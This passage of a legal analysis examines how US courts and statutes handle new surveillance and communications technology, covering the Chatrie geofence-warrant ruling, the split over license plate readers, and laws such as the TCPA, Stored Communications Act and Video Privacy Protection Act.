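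In 2026 a bipartisan group introduced a broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would also restrict these purchases. Supporters hoped to attach the restrictions to the renewal of Section 702, a foreign surveillance law that was about to expire. Congress did not agree on a renewal, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, without any new limit on buying data. Surveillance under that law can probably continue until about March 2027 because a court approved it before the lapse, so Congress has less reason to hurry.

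## Chatrie v. United States and the license plate reader cases of 2026

The agencies that bought location data without a warrant relied on the narrowness of *Carpenter*, which covered a week of cell-site records and left open shorter periods and other kinds of location data. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court settled much of this in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding that police conduct a search when they get even two hours of a phone's location history from Google. By October, trial judges disagreed about whether the same reasoning protects drivers from license plate readers.

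### How the police found Chatrie

A geofence warrant works much like a tower dump, except that police draw their own boundary around a crime scene and a company such as Google identifies the phones that were inside it at the time.

On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had approached from a neighboring church, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They got a warrant for data from Location History, a Google feature that more than 500 million people had switched on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, even when no one was using the phone, and it kept recording if the owner deleted the app they had used to turn it on.

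The warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

1. Google listed, without names, every phone within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
2. The police chose nine of them. Google then supplied two hours of locations for each, inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google gave them the users' names, email addresses and phone numbers.

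One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential neighborhood right after it.

The magistrate approved all three steps in advance. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" between steps and gave no criteria for doing so. Justice Jackson pointed out in a concurrence that the officers had first asked for fuller data on all 19 phones and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

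### Conflicting rulings in the appeals courts

The trial judge found in 2022 that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed. In 2024 a divided Fourth Circuit panel ruled against him for a different reason, holding that no search had occurred because he had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google.

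The full Fourth Circuit then reheard the case and split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. It upheld the trial judge's decision in one sentence, with many separate opinions. Most of the seven judges who found a search also thought the warrant was defective, but most of the judges who thought so would still have admitted the evidence on good-faith grounds.

The Fifth Circuit had meanwhile ruled the other way in *United States v. Smith* (2024), which is unrelated to the New York border case of the same name. It held that geofence warrants are *general warrants*, which let officials search without specifying whom or what they are looking for. British officials' use of such warrants was one of the abuses that led to the Fourth Amendment. According to Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, filed in support of the government, the court's two main reasons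 were that Google has to scan the records of millions of accounts to find the few that match, and that the warrants "never include a specific user to be identified".

By 2025, police in Texas could not lawfully use a geofence warrant, while police in Virginia had no binding ruling on whether they needed a warrant.

### The government's attempts to distinguish *Carpenter*

Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. She thought Location History was more revealing than the cell-site records in *Carpenter*. Those records placed a phone within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile, about 101 times a day. Location History placed it within about 20 meters, about 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Users also treated their Location History records as their own, for example by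 using them to look up a restaurant they had visited.

The government's main argument, also used in the worked example above, was that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defense lawyer, and that a geofence lets police choose such a place and see who was there. She also denied that surveillance becomes a search only once it "goes too far". The FBI had recorded just 18 minutes of Charles Katz's calls. A time limit also does little to restrain police who can look back over a complete record and pick the two hours they want.

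The number of records supports her. At one record every two minutes, two hours of Location History contain about 60 records, roughly as many as a phone company logged for Carpenter in 14 hours.

The government's lawyer then weakened its position at oral argument by conceding that following someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search. The lawyer said this did not matter because Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know what location data will show until they have them. So whether they are conducting a search cannot depend on what they find.

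The government next argued that Chatrie had opted in to Location History. A phone creates cell-site records automatically, but users have to turn on Location History, and only about a third of active Google accounts had done so. Kagan answered that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the feature. The prompt did not explain how often or how precisely Google would record their location. She added that people have to opt in to almost everything they do on a smartphone, including sending email and storing photos, so very little on a phone would have Fourth Amendment protection if opting in ended it.

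The broader point matters more for later cases because, unlike the facts about Google's prompts, it would also help someone whose app had clear prompts.

The last distinction was that Chatrie had been in public, and the government relied on *Knotts*, the beeper case. Kagan wrote that *Knotts* did not apply because the Court had confined it to "rudimentary" technology, and because the officers in that case had tracked a car on public roads, while a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices with its owner. Justice Alito objected in dissent that this geofence was centered on a credit union, a public place. Kagan answered that the circle also covered the church, and that the data from the second step showed people going to private homes, a school and a hospital.

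In Re's terms, the Court extended *Carpenter*, because the earlier opinion had declined to decide cases involving less than seven days of records. Kagan presented the result as following from *Carpenter*'s reasons, which fit the case. But the Fourth Circuit judges who found no search had not disobeyed binding precedent.

### Objections to the ruling

The vote was six to three, but only two Justices said there had been no search. Justice Thomas joined only the part of Justice Alito's dissent that argued the Court should not have decided the question.

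Alito thought the Court had discarded every limit that made *Carpenter* tolerable. The record in *Carpenter* covered a long period, gave a comprehensive picture of a person's life, and was one that nobody with a phone could avoid creating. He argued that Chatrie's claim was weaker in all three respects, because the police had two hours of data centered on a bank, from an optional feature that most account holders didn't use. He also argued that if the data happened to show someone inside a private place, a court could exclude that part and keep the rest, as the Court had done with the beeper evidence in *Karo*.

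He also asked where protection now ends. Card payments are about as hard to avoid as phones, and a bank statement can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a donation to a church. Yet *Miller* still lets police get bank records without a warrant. Alito listed Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments as records that could be just as revealing, and predicted that the majority's rule would not stay limited to location data.

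Justice Barrett's dissent is a single paragraph, but it may be harder to answer than Justice Alito's. The majority could dismiss much of his opinion as an attempt to reargue *Carpenter*, in which he had dissented, but it could not say that about hers, because she wrote that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*. She also did not join Alito's complaint that the Court should have stayed out of the case. She thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed.

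Justice Gorsuch agreed there had been a search but rejected the majority's reasoning. He asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two invades privacy when an officer may tail them for just as long. He also asked why location data are not "truly shared" with Google if bank records are shared with a bank. In his view, nobody can say what the *Katz* test means, and judges have no special ability to decide how much privacy people should expect.

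Gorsuch would have asked instead whether the records belonged to Chatrie. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects", which in the 18th century meant personal property. Google called the data "your" information in its terms and let users edit, export or delete it. Virginia law treats computer data as property. Gorsuch compared Google to a parking valet, who may hold a driver's keys without owning the car. Alito replied that the police had received only a spreadsheet of facts about where Chatrie had been, and that nobody owns facts.

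Kerr considered a similar theory in his brief and found it plausible but not proven. He agreed that people keep their rights in files they store with a company, as they would in a rented locker. But a locker's user decides what goes into it, while Google generated these records itself. As Kerr understood the evidence, a user could delete an entry but not edit it.

Kerr argued mainly that *Carpenter*, which he reads as an example of equilibrium-adjustment, does not protect people who opt in. In his view, people had to carry a phone but could choose whether Google kept a record of their movements. He also doubted that geofencing had increased police power much, and called it "mostly a dud". Richard Salgado, who helped create Google's policy on geofence warrants, told him that they were little more than "investigative lottery tickets" and that police abandoned many of them before the third step.

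The failure rate helps the government's case less than it seems to, because if most geofence warrants failed, the police were collecting bystanders' movements and usually getting nothing useful. Kerr acknowledges in a footnote that a low success rate would also have given Chatrie a good basis for arguing that the warrant lacked probable cause.

Kerr disagreed with his own side about whether the length of the record should matter. He urged the Court to reject any distinction between short and long periods, because police could get around a seven-day limit by asking for six days and 23 hours, and then asking again. Kagan made much the same argument. After the decision, Kerr called the opinion "surprising" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* and said people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their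 phones than in what they do at home.

### Questions the Court left open

The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit without deciding whether the search was lawful. The Fourth Circuit is to consider whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each of the three steps. Jackson and Sotomayor would have held at least the second and third steps invalid, because officers, not a judge, chose whose data to examine. Kerr thought the first step was probably valid, because it covered a small area and one hour, but was unsure about the second.

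It is also unclear whether any geofence warrant can be valid. If the Fifth Circuit was right in *Smith* that none can, calling the method a search amounts to banning it. Kerr argues that *Smith* was wrong because a computer that checks an account and finds no match reveals nothing about the account's owner, just as a drug dog that does not react reveals nothing about a bag. He also cites *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), in which the Court allowed a warrant to search a student newspaper's office for photographs that might identify unknown protesters.

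Kerr's argument has not persuaded every judge since *Chatrie*. In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Chatrie* when he ruled that tower dumps are general warrants, according to *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026).

The ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself. The Court declined to consider the good-faith exception, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that it will almost certainly apply, because the officers had relied on a magistrate's warrant. Alito called the majority opinion "advisory" for this reason. Kagan answered that courts may decide the Fourth Amendment question first to guide police in future. Tokson and Gentithes found that appeals courts often admit the evidence and leave that question undecided instead.

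The ruling also does not prevent police from getting location data without a warrant in an emergency, and it leaves open whether records other than location data are protected. NC Criminal Law gives the example of warrants for the identities of people who searched Google for a particular phrase. The third-party doctrine might still leave those records unprotected, but after *Chatrie* a lawyer would hesitate to rely on that doctrine.

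### Ten years from the first warrant to the ruling

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing Location History on users' own devices instead of its servers, and it told the U.S. Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for those data. The Court ruled in June 2026, just over seven years after the robbery. By then, police had used the method on Google for about nine years without a Supreme Court decision, and it had stopped working nearly a year earlier.

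Alito thought this was a good reason not to take the case. Google was the only company known to comply with geofence warrants, although Apple, Uber and others had received them. He warned the Court against making broad statements about an obsolete procedure.

NC Criminal Law points out, however, that many other apps still collect location data. It gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice says that the company collects customers' precise location and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep the information. A ruling limited to Google's feature would have covered almost nothing, but Kagan wrote about phone location records in general, so police who want such data from Starbucks will normally need a warrant.

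The delay still had a drawback. Kerr has advised the Court to wait until a technology settles before ruling on it, but this one was used thousands of times a year and then disappeared. For most of that time, the main national limit on geofence warrants was the three-step procedure, which a company had helped write. That company later ended the practice by changing where it stored its data, and no court had ordered it to take either step.

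### License plate readers before *Chatrie*

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and stores the time and place in a searchable database. Flock Safety, a leading supplier, connects its customers' cameras so police in one state can search sightings from others. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in May 2025 officers in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death.

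Courts had almost always let police use these databases without a warrant. In a January 2026 press release, *Federal court in Norfolk, VA upholds constitutionality of license plate recognition technology* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), Flock's chief legal officer counted more than 30 state and federal courts that had found no search. The Fifth Circuit agreed in March in *United States v. Porter*, where Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the use of a plate reader "did not constitute a search", so police needed no warrant. The Fifth Circuit had restricted geofence warrants more than any other court.

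Most of the earlier cases involved few sightings. Judge Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio listed them in *United States v. Sturdivant*, which the blog post *N.D.Ohio* quotes. Police had obtained two images in one case, three locations in another, and about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks in a third. A few cases involved many more sightings. In *United States v. Bowers* (2021), police got 106 results from 33 locations over four and a half months, and in another case a single Flock query returned the maximum of 2,500 results.

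Some judges who ruled for the police did so uneasily. Calabrese refused to exclude the evidence against Sturdivant, a robbery suspect, but called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question". He warned that the technology had made a "qualitative leap forward" and that police who used it without a warrant risked having their evidence excluded.

In *United States v. Martin* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia also allowed Flock evidence, writing that he had to rule on the facts as they were and could not speculate about what plate readers might do in future. Judge Mark Davis of the same court quoted that remark in *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a suit by residents against the city's cameras. He agreed that courts should not extend such rulings automatically, because the constitutional balance could tip the other way as the networks grow.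 But he ruled that Norfolk's 176 cameras were not enough to tip it, according to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*.

### The first rulings after *Chatrie*

A federal trial court in California issued the first known ruling in September 2026, in *United States v. Riley* (unrelated to the phone case *Riley v. California*). Police investigating two kidnappings had checked the Flock cameras of Culver City and Carson and found four photographs of the suspect's car in each city. In a passage Kerr quotes in Reason, the court explained that this was not a search because eight photographs could not produce "an all-encompassing record" of the man's movements, reveal his associations, or let police reconstruct his whole route.

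On October 1, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma ruled the other way in the case of Melisa Kyle. In May, a Tulsa County deputy had seen Kyle's car change lanes without signaling. The plate was from California, so he looked it up in Flock's national database, which showed more than fifty sightings in several states over the previous month. He stopped the car, questioned Kyle about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

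Hill held that the deputy needed a warrant to search the database, and she excluded the drugs. Smalley reports that Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and described the technology as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice", borrowing the phrase from *Knotts*. Hill accepted that Flock's records are less detailed than a phone's, but she thought they became a constitutional problem once police could catalog people's whereabouts over a long period and use the information for any purpose. She responded to the argument that cars travel in public by pointing out that phones do too.

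In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning, which a defendant charged with taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked him to follow. Sanders reports that Lewis relied on the statement in *Knotts* that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. Lewis described each sighting as "a snapshot" that exists only if someone drives past a camera. Hill had warned that the growing network could resemble a fleet of drones over a whole city. Lewis replied, in nearly the same words as the *Martin* ruling, that he could not speculate about the future. Davis had quoted those words in Norfolk as a reason not to treat the earlier rulings as permanent, but Lewis used them to reach the same result as those rulings.

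### Does *Chatrie* cover plate readers?

The number of sightings does not explain these results very well. *Bowers* involved 106 sightings, about twice as many as Kyle's case, though over a longer period. The number may also be irrelevant, because in *Chatrie* the Court refused to let the amount of data decide whether police had conducted a search. If that principle applies to plate readers, the California police conducted a search when they looked up a single photograph. Yet both the California court and Hill emphasized the amount of data police had obtained, the court because it was small and Hill because it was large.

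The Court in *Chatrie* did not hold, however, that every database gets this treatment. Kagan's answer on duration assumed that police were choosing from a nearly complete record, so the better question is how close to complete a plate reader database is.

| | Cell-site records in *Carpenter* | Location History in *Chatrie* | Flock data in Kyle's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records per day | About 101 | About 720 | About 2 |
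| What each record shows | An area of 1/8 to 4 square miles | A position within about 20 meters | A car passing a camera |
| Private places | Yes | Yes, sometimes the floor of a building | No |
| Lets police look back in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can people avoid it? | Only by giving up their phone | Yes, but Google urged them to turn it on | Only by not driving past cameras |

On these figures, Flock's record of Kyle was far from complete. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court’s Chatrie decision actually means for ALPR technology* likewise argues that plate readers produce only "discrete observations of vehicles on public roadways" and cannot monitor anyone continuously. Flock has an obvious interest in the answer, but plate readers do differ from continuous monitoring. The difference will shrink as cities install more cameras, and it depends on which cameras one counts, since Norfolk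 had 176 and the Texas officers could search 83,000.

Coin Center's *Flock is different* argues that drivers need more protection than phone users in one respect, because people can leave a phone at home but the law requires them to display a license plate. This is a good answer to any claim that drivers volunteer their data, but a weaker one to *Knotts*, because the law requires plates so that others can identify a car on the road.

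Only one of Kagan's two reasons for not applying *Knotts* to Location History also applies to plate readers. A searchable national database is not rudimentary, which helps the driver, but it records cars only on public roads, which helps the police. Under Horty's model, neither *Knotts* nor *Chatrie* determines the result, because each side can point to a factor missing from the precedent it wants to avoid, so Hill and Lewis were both free to rule as they did.

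Hill's strongest facts may matter less than they seem to. The deputy searched a month of Kyle's travels for almost no reason, while the California police were investigating kidnappings. That difference should affect whether a search was reasonable but not whether one occurred, just as the officers' probable cause should not have counted in *Hammond*.

### Tokson, Kerr and the pending appeals

Tokson and Kerr both think the law on plate readers is changing, but Tokson thinks it has changed further. He concluded in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, published on November 10, 2026, that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. Kerr wrote in *Reason* in September that there was "good reason to believe" *Chatrie* would cause courts to rethink the issue. He was describing a ruling in favor of the police, and he stressed that it came from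 a single trial court.

Kerr's caution looks wiser for now. Hill held only that police needed a warrant to search a month of one driver's movements, not that the cameras are unconstitutional. Lewis disagreed with her two weeks after Tokson's article appeared. Tokson's own study of *Carpenter* is another reason to wait, since lower courts found a search in only about a third of the cases where they decided the question. But Kerr expects *Chatrie* to reach plate readers even though he argued for the government in that case, which makes his prediction more credible.

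Political pressure may limit license plate readers sooner than the courts do. Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have canceled or declined to renew contracts for the cameras, after protests and many reports of officers using the cameras to stalk women. He also notes that defenders cite studies suggesting the cameras reduce car thefts.

The Eleventh Circuit may be the first appeals court to rule on plate readers after *Chatrie*. On July 29, 2026, it heard argument in *United States v. Slaybaugh*, an appeal from an earlier decision by Judge Lewis, and it appears not to have ruled yet. Sixteen states support the government in the Office of the Georgia Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae State of Georgia and 15 Other States* (2026), but they filed it in February, four months before *Chatrie*. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling will bind Lewis in future cases.

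The Norfolk residents have also appealed, and their case goes to the Fourth Circuit. That court's 2021 ruling against Baltimore's surveillance planes is a useful precedent for them, even though the planes photographed people only outdoors. Flock expects an appeal in Kyle's case as well, which would go to the Tenth Circuit. That court found no search in *Hay*, the Kansas pole camera case. The government could also argue that the deputy acted in good faith, since he searched the database a month before *Chatrie* was decided. But to rely on *Davis*, it would have to identify a binding appellate precedent that allowed the search, and rulings by other trial judges would not be enough.

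## Statutes written around one technology, 1986 to 2025

Judges Hill and Lewis could disagree about license plate readers because no precedent settled the question. A judge applying a statute has less freedom. Legislators choose the statute's exact words, and those words bind in every case they cover, so a judge may not distinguish the statute by adding an exception for facts Congress did not foresee. But the judge must still decide whether the words cover the new facts. If a definition has three requirements and a new device meets only two, the statute does not apply to it, however closely it resembles devices the statute covers.

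Courts can also extend a precedent, as the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to two hours of data in *Chatrie*, but they rarely claim the power to extend a statutory definition. When a definition does not cover a new technology, usually only the legislature can change it. In an early example, *Goldman*, the 1934 wiretap statute did not stop agents from listening through a wall.

The Supreme Court's interpretation of a statute is a precedent that the Court is especially reluctant to overrule. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), a patent case, Justice Kagan explained that this is because people who dislike such a decision can ask Congress to change the law. The Court abandoned *Olmstead*'s reading of the Constitution in *Katz*, but it would more likely leave a similar mistake about a statute for Congress to correct.

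### Autodialers and the number generator

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that companies make with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and can dial numbers automatically. Telemarketers at the time had machines that called numbers at random or in order. Later, more of them used software that dialed from lists of chosen numbers.

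Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook about logins to an account he had never had, and he could not get them to stop. Facebook's system stored his number in a database and texted it automatically. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), he argued to the U.S. Supreme Court that in the statute's definition of an autodialer, the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applied only to "produce", so a machine that merely stored numbers and dialed them was an autodialer. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the Court, held that the phrase applied to "store" as well. Facebook's system was therefore not an autodialer, because it did not use a generator.

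Sotomayor's reading is the more natural one, though it makes "store" nearly redundant, since few machines use a number generator to store numbers. She also argued that it suited the harms Congress had found. Random dialing could reach emergency lines, and sequential dialing could tie up all of a business's lines at once. Duguid's reading would have covered almost every modern cell phone, and she wrote that this would take "a chainsaw" to problems for which Congress had meant to use "a scalpel" (quoted in SCOTUSblog).

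Duguid warned that number generators were a "senescent technology", one likely to become outdated quickly. The Court answered that it could not rewrite the Act to keep it up to date. At oral argument, however, Sotomayor had raised the opposite problem. If the Act now covered every smartphone, she asked, wasn't it Congress's job "to update the TCPA to bring it in line with the times"? Congress could have amended the Act whichever side won, but the Court's narrow reading meant that consumers, instead of companies, would have to ask for the amendment.

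Duguid's lawyer told Voice of America that anyone could now avoid liability by using technology like Facebook's. He was largely right about autodialers. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that an autodialer's number generator must create telephone numbers, so software that only calls a stored list in random order is not an autodialer. But the Act separately restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and *Duguid* did not change that rule. It still protects people from recorded sales calls, but not from texts, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023) that texts do not contain a voice.

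Within months of *Duguid*, Florida's legislature restricted sales calls made with an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of numbers, wording that covered software that dialed from a list. After many lawsuits, the legislature changed "or" to "and" in 2023, so the law covered only systems that did both. Congress had not changed the federal definition by the end of 2025.

### Email older than 180 days

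Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over an email that has been in "electronic storage" for "one hundred and eighty days or less". For an older email, the Act lets investigators use a subpoena, or a court order that requires less than probable cause, if they notify the customer, though they can often delay the notice.

This distinction made some sense in 1986, when storage was expensive. People usually downloaded their messages from their provider and kept them on their own computers. A message still on the provider's system after six months looked abandoned. Then webmail companies began to offer enough free storage for users to keep everything. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it gave each user a gigabyte and encouraged them to archive messages instead of deleting them. An old email on a server was now more likely to be one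 its owner wanted to keep.

The autodialer definition failed because its words did not cover the new equipment. The words of the 180-day rule did cover a Gmail account, but Congress's reason for the rule did not apply to one. A court following a precedent could have asked whether the old reason still applied, as Chief Justice Roberts did for phones in *Riley*, but it could not exempt webmail from the Act on that ground. A defendant therefore had to argue that the rule was unconstitutional.

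The Sixth Circuit accepted that argument in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of an herbal supplement seller's emails from his provider without a warrant. The court compared email to letters and phone calls and held that the government needs a warrant to obtain its contents, even if the Act allows access without one. The court still allowed the emails as evidence because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

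*Warshak* binds only courts in four states, but large email providers began to insist on warrants everywhere. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled basis for treating older emails differently. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require warrants for emails of any age. The Senate never voted on the bill, partly because of objections from agencies that cannot get warrants in civil cases, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. An obsolete definition may therefore stay in the law even when nearly everyone agrees that it is obsolete.

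The term "electronic storage" was also hard to apply. Congress defined it to include copies that a provider keeps "for purposes of backup protection". In *Jennings v. Jennings* (2012), a woman guessed the answers to a man's security questions and read emails that he had already opened and left in his Yahoo account. He sued under the part of the Act that forbids breaking into stored email. The lead opinion in South Carolina's Supreme Court reasoned that a backup requires another copy, and the man had none, so the Act did not protect these emails. In 1986, he would probably have had another copy on his own computer.

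### From videotapes to streaming

Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988 after a newspaper published a list of the videotapes that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. The act forbids a "video tape service provider" to knowingly disclose what a customer watched without the customer's consent. The U.S. Code's *Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records* applies the term to businesses that rent, sell or deliver "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials".

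Viewers accused Hulu, a streaming service that didn't deal in tapes, of sending their viewing choices to Facebook and advertising companies. In *In re Hulu Privacy Litigation* (2012), Hulu argued before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that "materials" meant physical objects. A 1988 Senate report partly supported Hulu, because the report's examples of similar materials (laser discs, open-reel movies and an interactive disc format) were all physical.

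Judge Beeler nonetheless ruled for the viewers on this point. She wrote that the definition "is about the video content, not about how that content was delivered". The same Senate report discussed privacy in an age of networked computers at length, and she concluded that Congress had added the words about similar materials so that the protection would last as technology changed. Because the Act said "similar", she had to decide which similarities mattered, much as judges do when they decide how abstractly to describe the facts of a precedent. Congress gave her reading some support in January 2013, when it amended the Act to let customers consent "through an electronic means using the Internet", a change that would be odd if the Act covered only video stores.

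The viewers still lost in 2015, because they could not show that Hulu knew Facebook would connect users' identities with the videos they watched. Other parts of the Act have since proved harder to apply online. The Act protects information that "identifies a person" as having requested particular videos, and in *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025) the Second Circuit held that this means information an ordinary person could use to identify someone. That test suits a list of rentals in a newspaper better than a message from one computer to another. A user's ID number that a website sends to Facebook inside a string of computer code does not meet the test, although Facebook can instantly match the number to a name.

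The U.S. Supreme Court is now considering who counts as a "consumer", which the Act defines as a renter, purchaser or "subscriber of goods or services" from a provider. Michael Salazar signed up for an online newsletter from 247Sports, a college sports site owned by Paramount, and watched videos there. He alleges that tracking code called the Meta pixel sent Facebook a record of which videos he watched. The Sixth Circuit ruled against him because he had subscribed to a newsletter and not to videos. The Second Circuit had ruled in his favor on similar facts when he sued the National Basketball Association.

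Reporters disagreed about how the argument in *Salazar v. Paramount* went on October 14, 2026. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the Justices would probably side with Salazar but might limit the law in other ways, while Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* stressed their fear of a flood of lawsuits. Damages could be large because courts can award $2,500 to each person whose information a company disclosed. More than half of the companies in the S&P 500 use the pixel, according to a study cited in Balls & Strikes' *The Supreme Court's Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026), a commentary that sharply criticizes the conservative Justices.

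At the argument, Justice Alito said the law was "based on the technology of the 1980s", and Justice Kavanaugh remarked that Congress had not been thinking about targeted advertising. After *Duguid*, these are weak reasons to rule against Salazar, because a Court that may not update an old definition to cover new technology should not limit one to old technology either. Justice Thomas made a better argument when he suggested that "goods or services" from a video provider would naturally mean video-related ones, a limit that would also have applied to a video store's newsletter in 1988. The Court appears not to have ruled yet. Even if Paramount wins on Thomas's reading, the Act will still protect people who subscribe to a streaming service.

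### Aereo's thousands of antennas

Copyright law had already failed once to cover a new way of delivering television. In the 1960s, cable companies put antennas on hills and sent broadcast programs to subscribers by wire. Copyright owners had the exclusive right to "perform" their works publicly, but the Supreme Court held in 1968 and again in 1974 that cable companies only helped viewers receive programs and did not perform them.

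Congress rejected both decisions in the Copyright Act of 1976. Under the new law, a company performs a work publicly if it transmits the work to the public "by means of any device or process", even if people receive it in different places or at different times.

Aereo tried to design a service that these words did not cover. Its subscribers paid monthly to watch broadcast television over the internet, and Aereo paid the copyright owners nothing. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a program, a server assigned that person an antenna, saved a separate copy and streamed it a few seconds behind the broadcast. Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment, so the subscriber performed the program. It also argued that each transmission was private, because only one person could receive it. The Second Circuit agreed that the transmissions were private.

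In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three. Justice Breyer's majority opinion admitted that the word "perform", taken alone, did not clearly cover Aereo. But Congress had rewritten the law to cover cable companies, and Aereo did almost exactly what they did. The main difference was that cable signals flowed constantly, while Aereo's equipment ran only when a subscriber clicked. Breyer thought this meant nothing to the subscriber or the broadcaster. Aereo also used a separate antenna and made a separate copy for each subscriber, but Breyer asked why "any of these technological differences" should matter. If they did, he reasoned, cable companies could stop paying copyright owners by installing the same equipment.

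Justice Scalia, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the subscriber performed the program by choosing it. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. He called the majority's test "looks-like-cable-TV" and warned that it would confuse people for years. He added that if Aereo had found a loophole, it was Congress's job to close it.

Scalia was right that the test was loose, and its looseness soon hurt Aereo. The 1976 Act gives cable systems a license to retransmit broadcasts for a fee set by law, so Aereo applied for that license. The Copyright Office refused to process the application, and a trial judge held that resembling a cable company for one part of the Act did not make Aereo a cable system under another. Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014.

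Breyer's approach also depended on an unusually clear history, because Congress had already decided how to treat cable and the Court could compare Aereo with it. The Court expressly left open how the law applies to other services, such as those where the user plays a larger part in choosing the content. A court would find it harder to disregard how a product was engineered if the product had no such predecessor.

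### AI voices and the weight of an agency's reading

An agency can sometimes apply an old definition to new technology faster than a court or legislature. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. In February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the 1991 telephone law, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under that law, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent.

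The FCC had an easier task than Duguid because Congress had specified how an autodialer handles numbers but not how a machine produces an artificial voice. The word "artificial" therefore fits a cloned voice as well as it fits the speech synthesizers of 1991. A harder case is the software that some call centers use to change a worker's accent during a live conversation. A person is speaking, but the customer hears sound that a computer generated.

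Courts now give less weight to rulings like this one. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered, even if they would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may treat an agency's view as evidence, especially if the agency adopted it early and kept to it. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term.

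*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) removed another protection for the FCC's interpretations of the law. The telephone law also restricts advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine", defined partly as equipment that can copy text from a "regular telephone line" onto paper. A chiropractic practice sued over unwanted faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that online services that deliver faxes by email were not fax machines. The trial judge treated that decision as binding because a federal statute lets only appeals courts review the FCC's orders. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a trial judge in such a lawsuit must interpret the law independently, giving the agency's view only "appropriate respect".

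So a company sued over an AI voice can now ask the trial judge to reject the FCC's ruling. It would probably lose, because "artificial" plainly describes a cloned voice. The FCC's position that texts are "calls", which it has held since 2003, is more vulnerable. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Thomas questioned it during the *Duguid* argument. In July 2025, a month after *McLaughlin*, a federal judge in Illinois held that a text is not a "telephone call" under the section that lets people sue over violations of the do-not-call rules, though other trial judges disagreed.

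Courts' new independence does not always favor companies. In *McLaughlin*, the FCC had read the law narrowly, and the ruling gave the chiropractors another chance to argue for a broader reading. Businesses and consumers can no longer rely on the FCC to settle what a word in an old statute means.

### Should legislatures name the technology?

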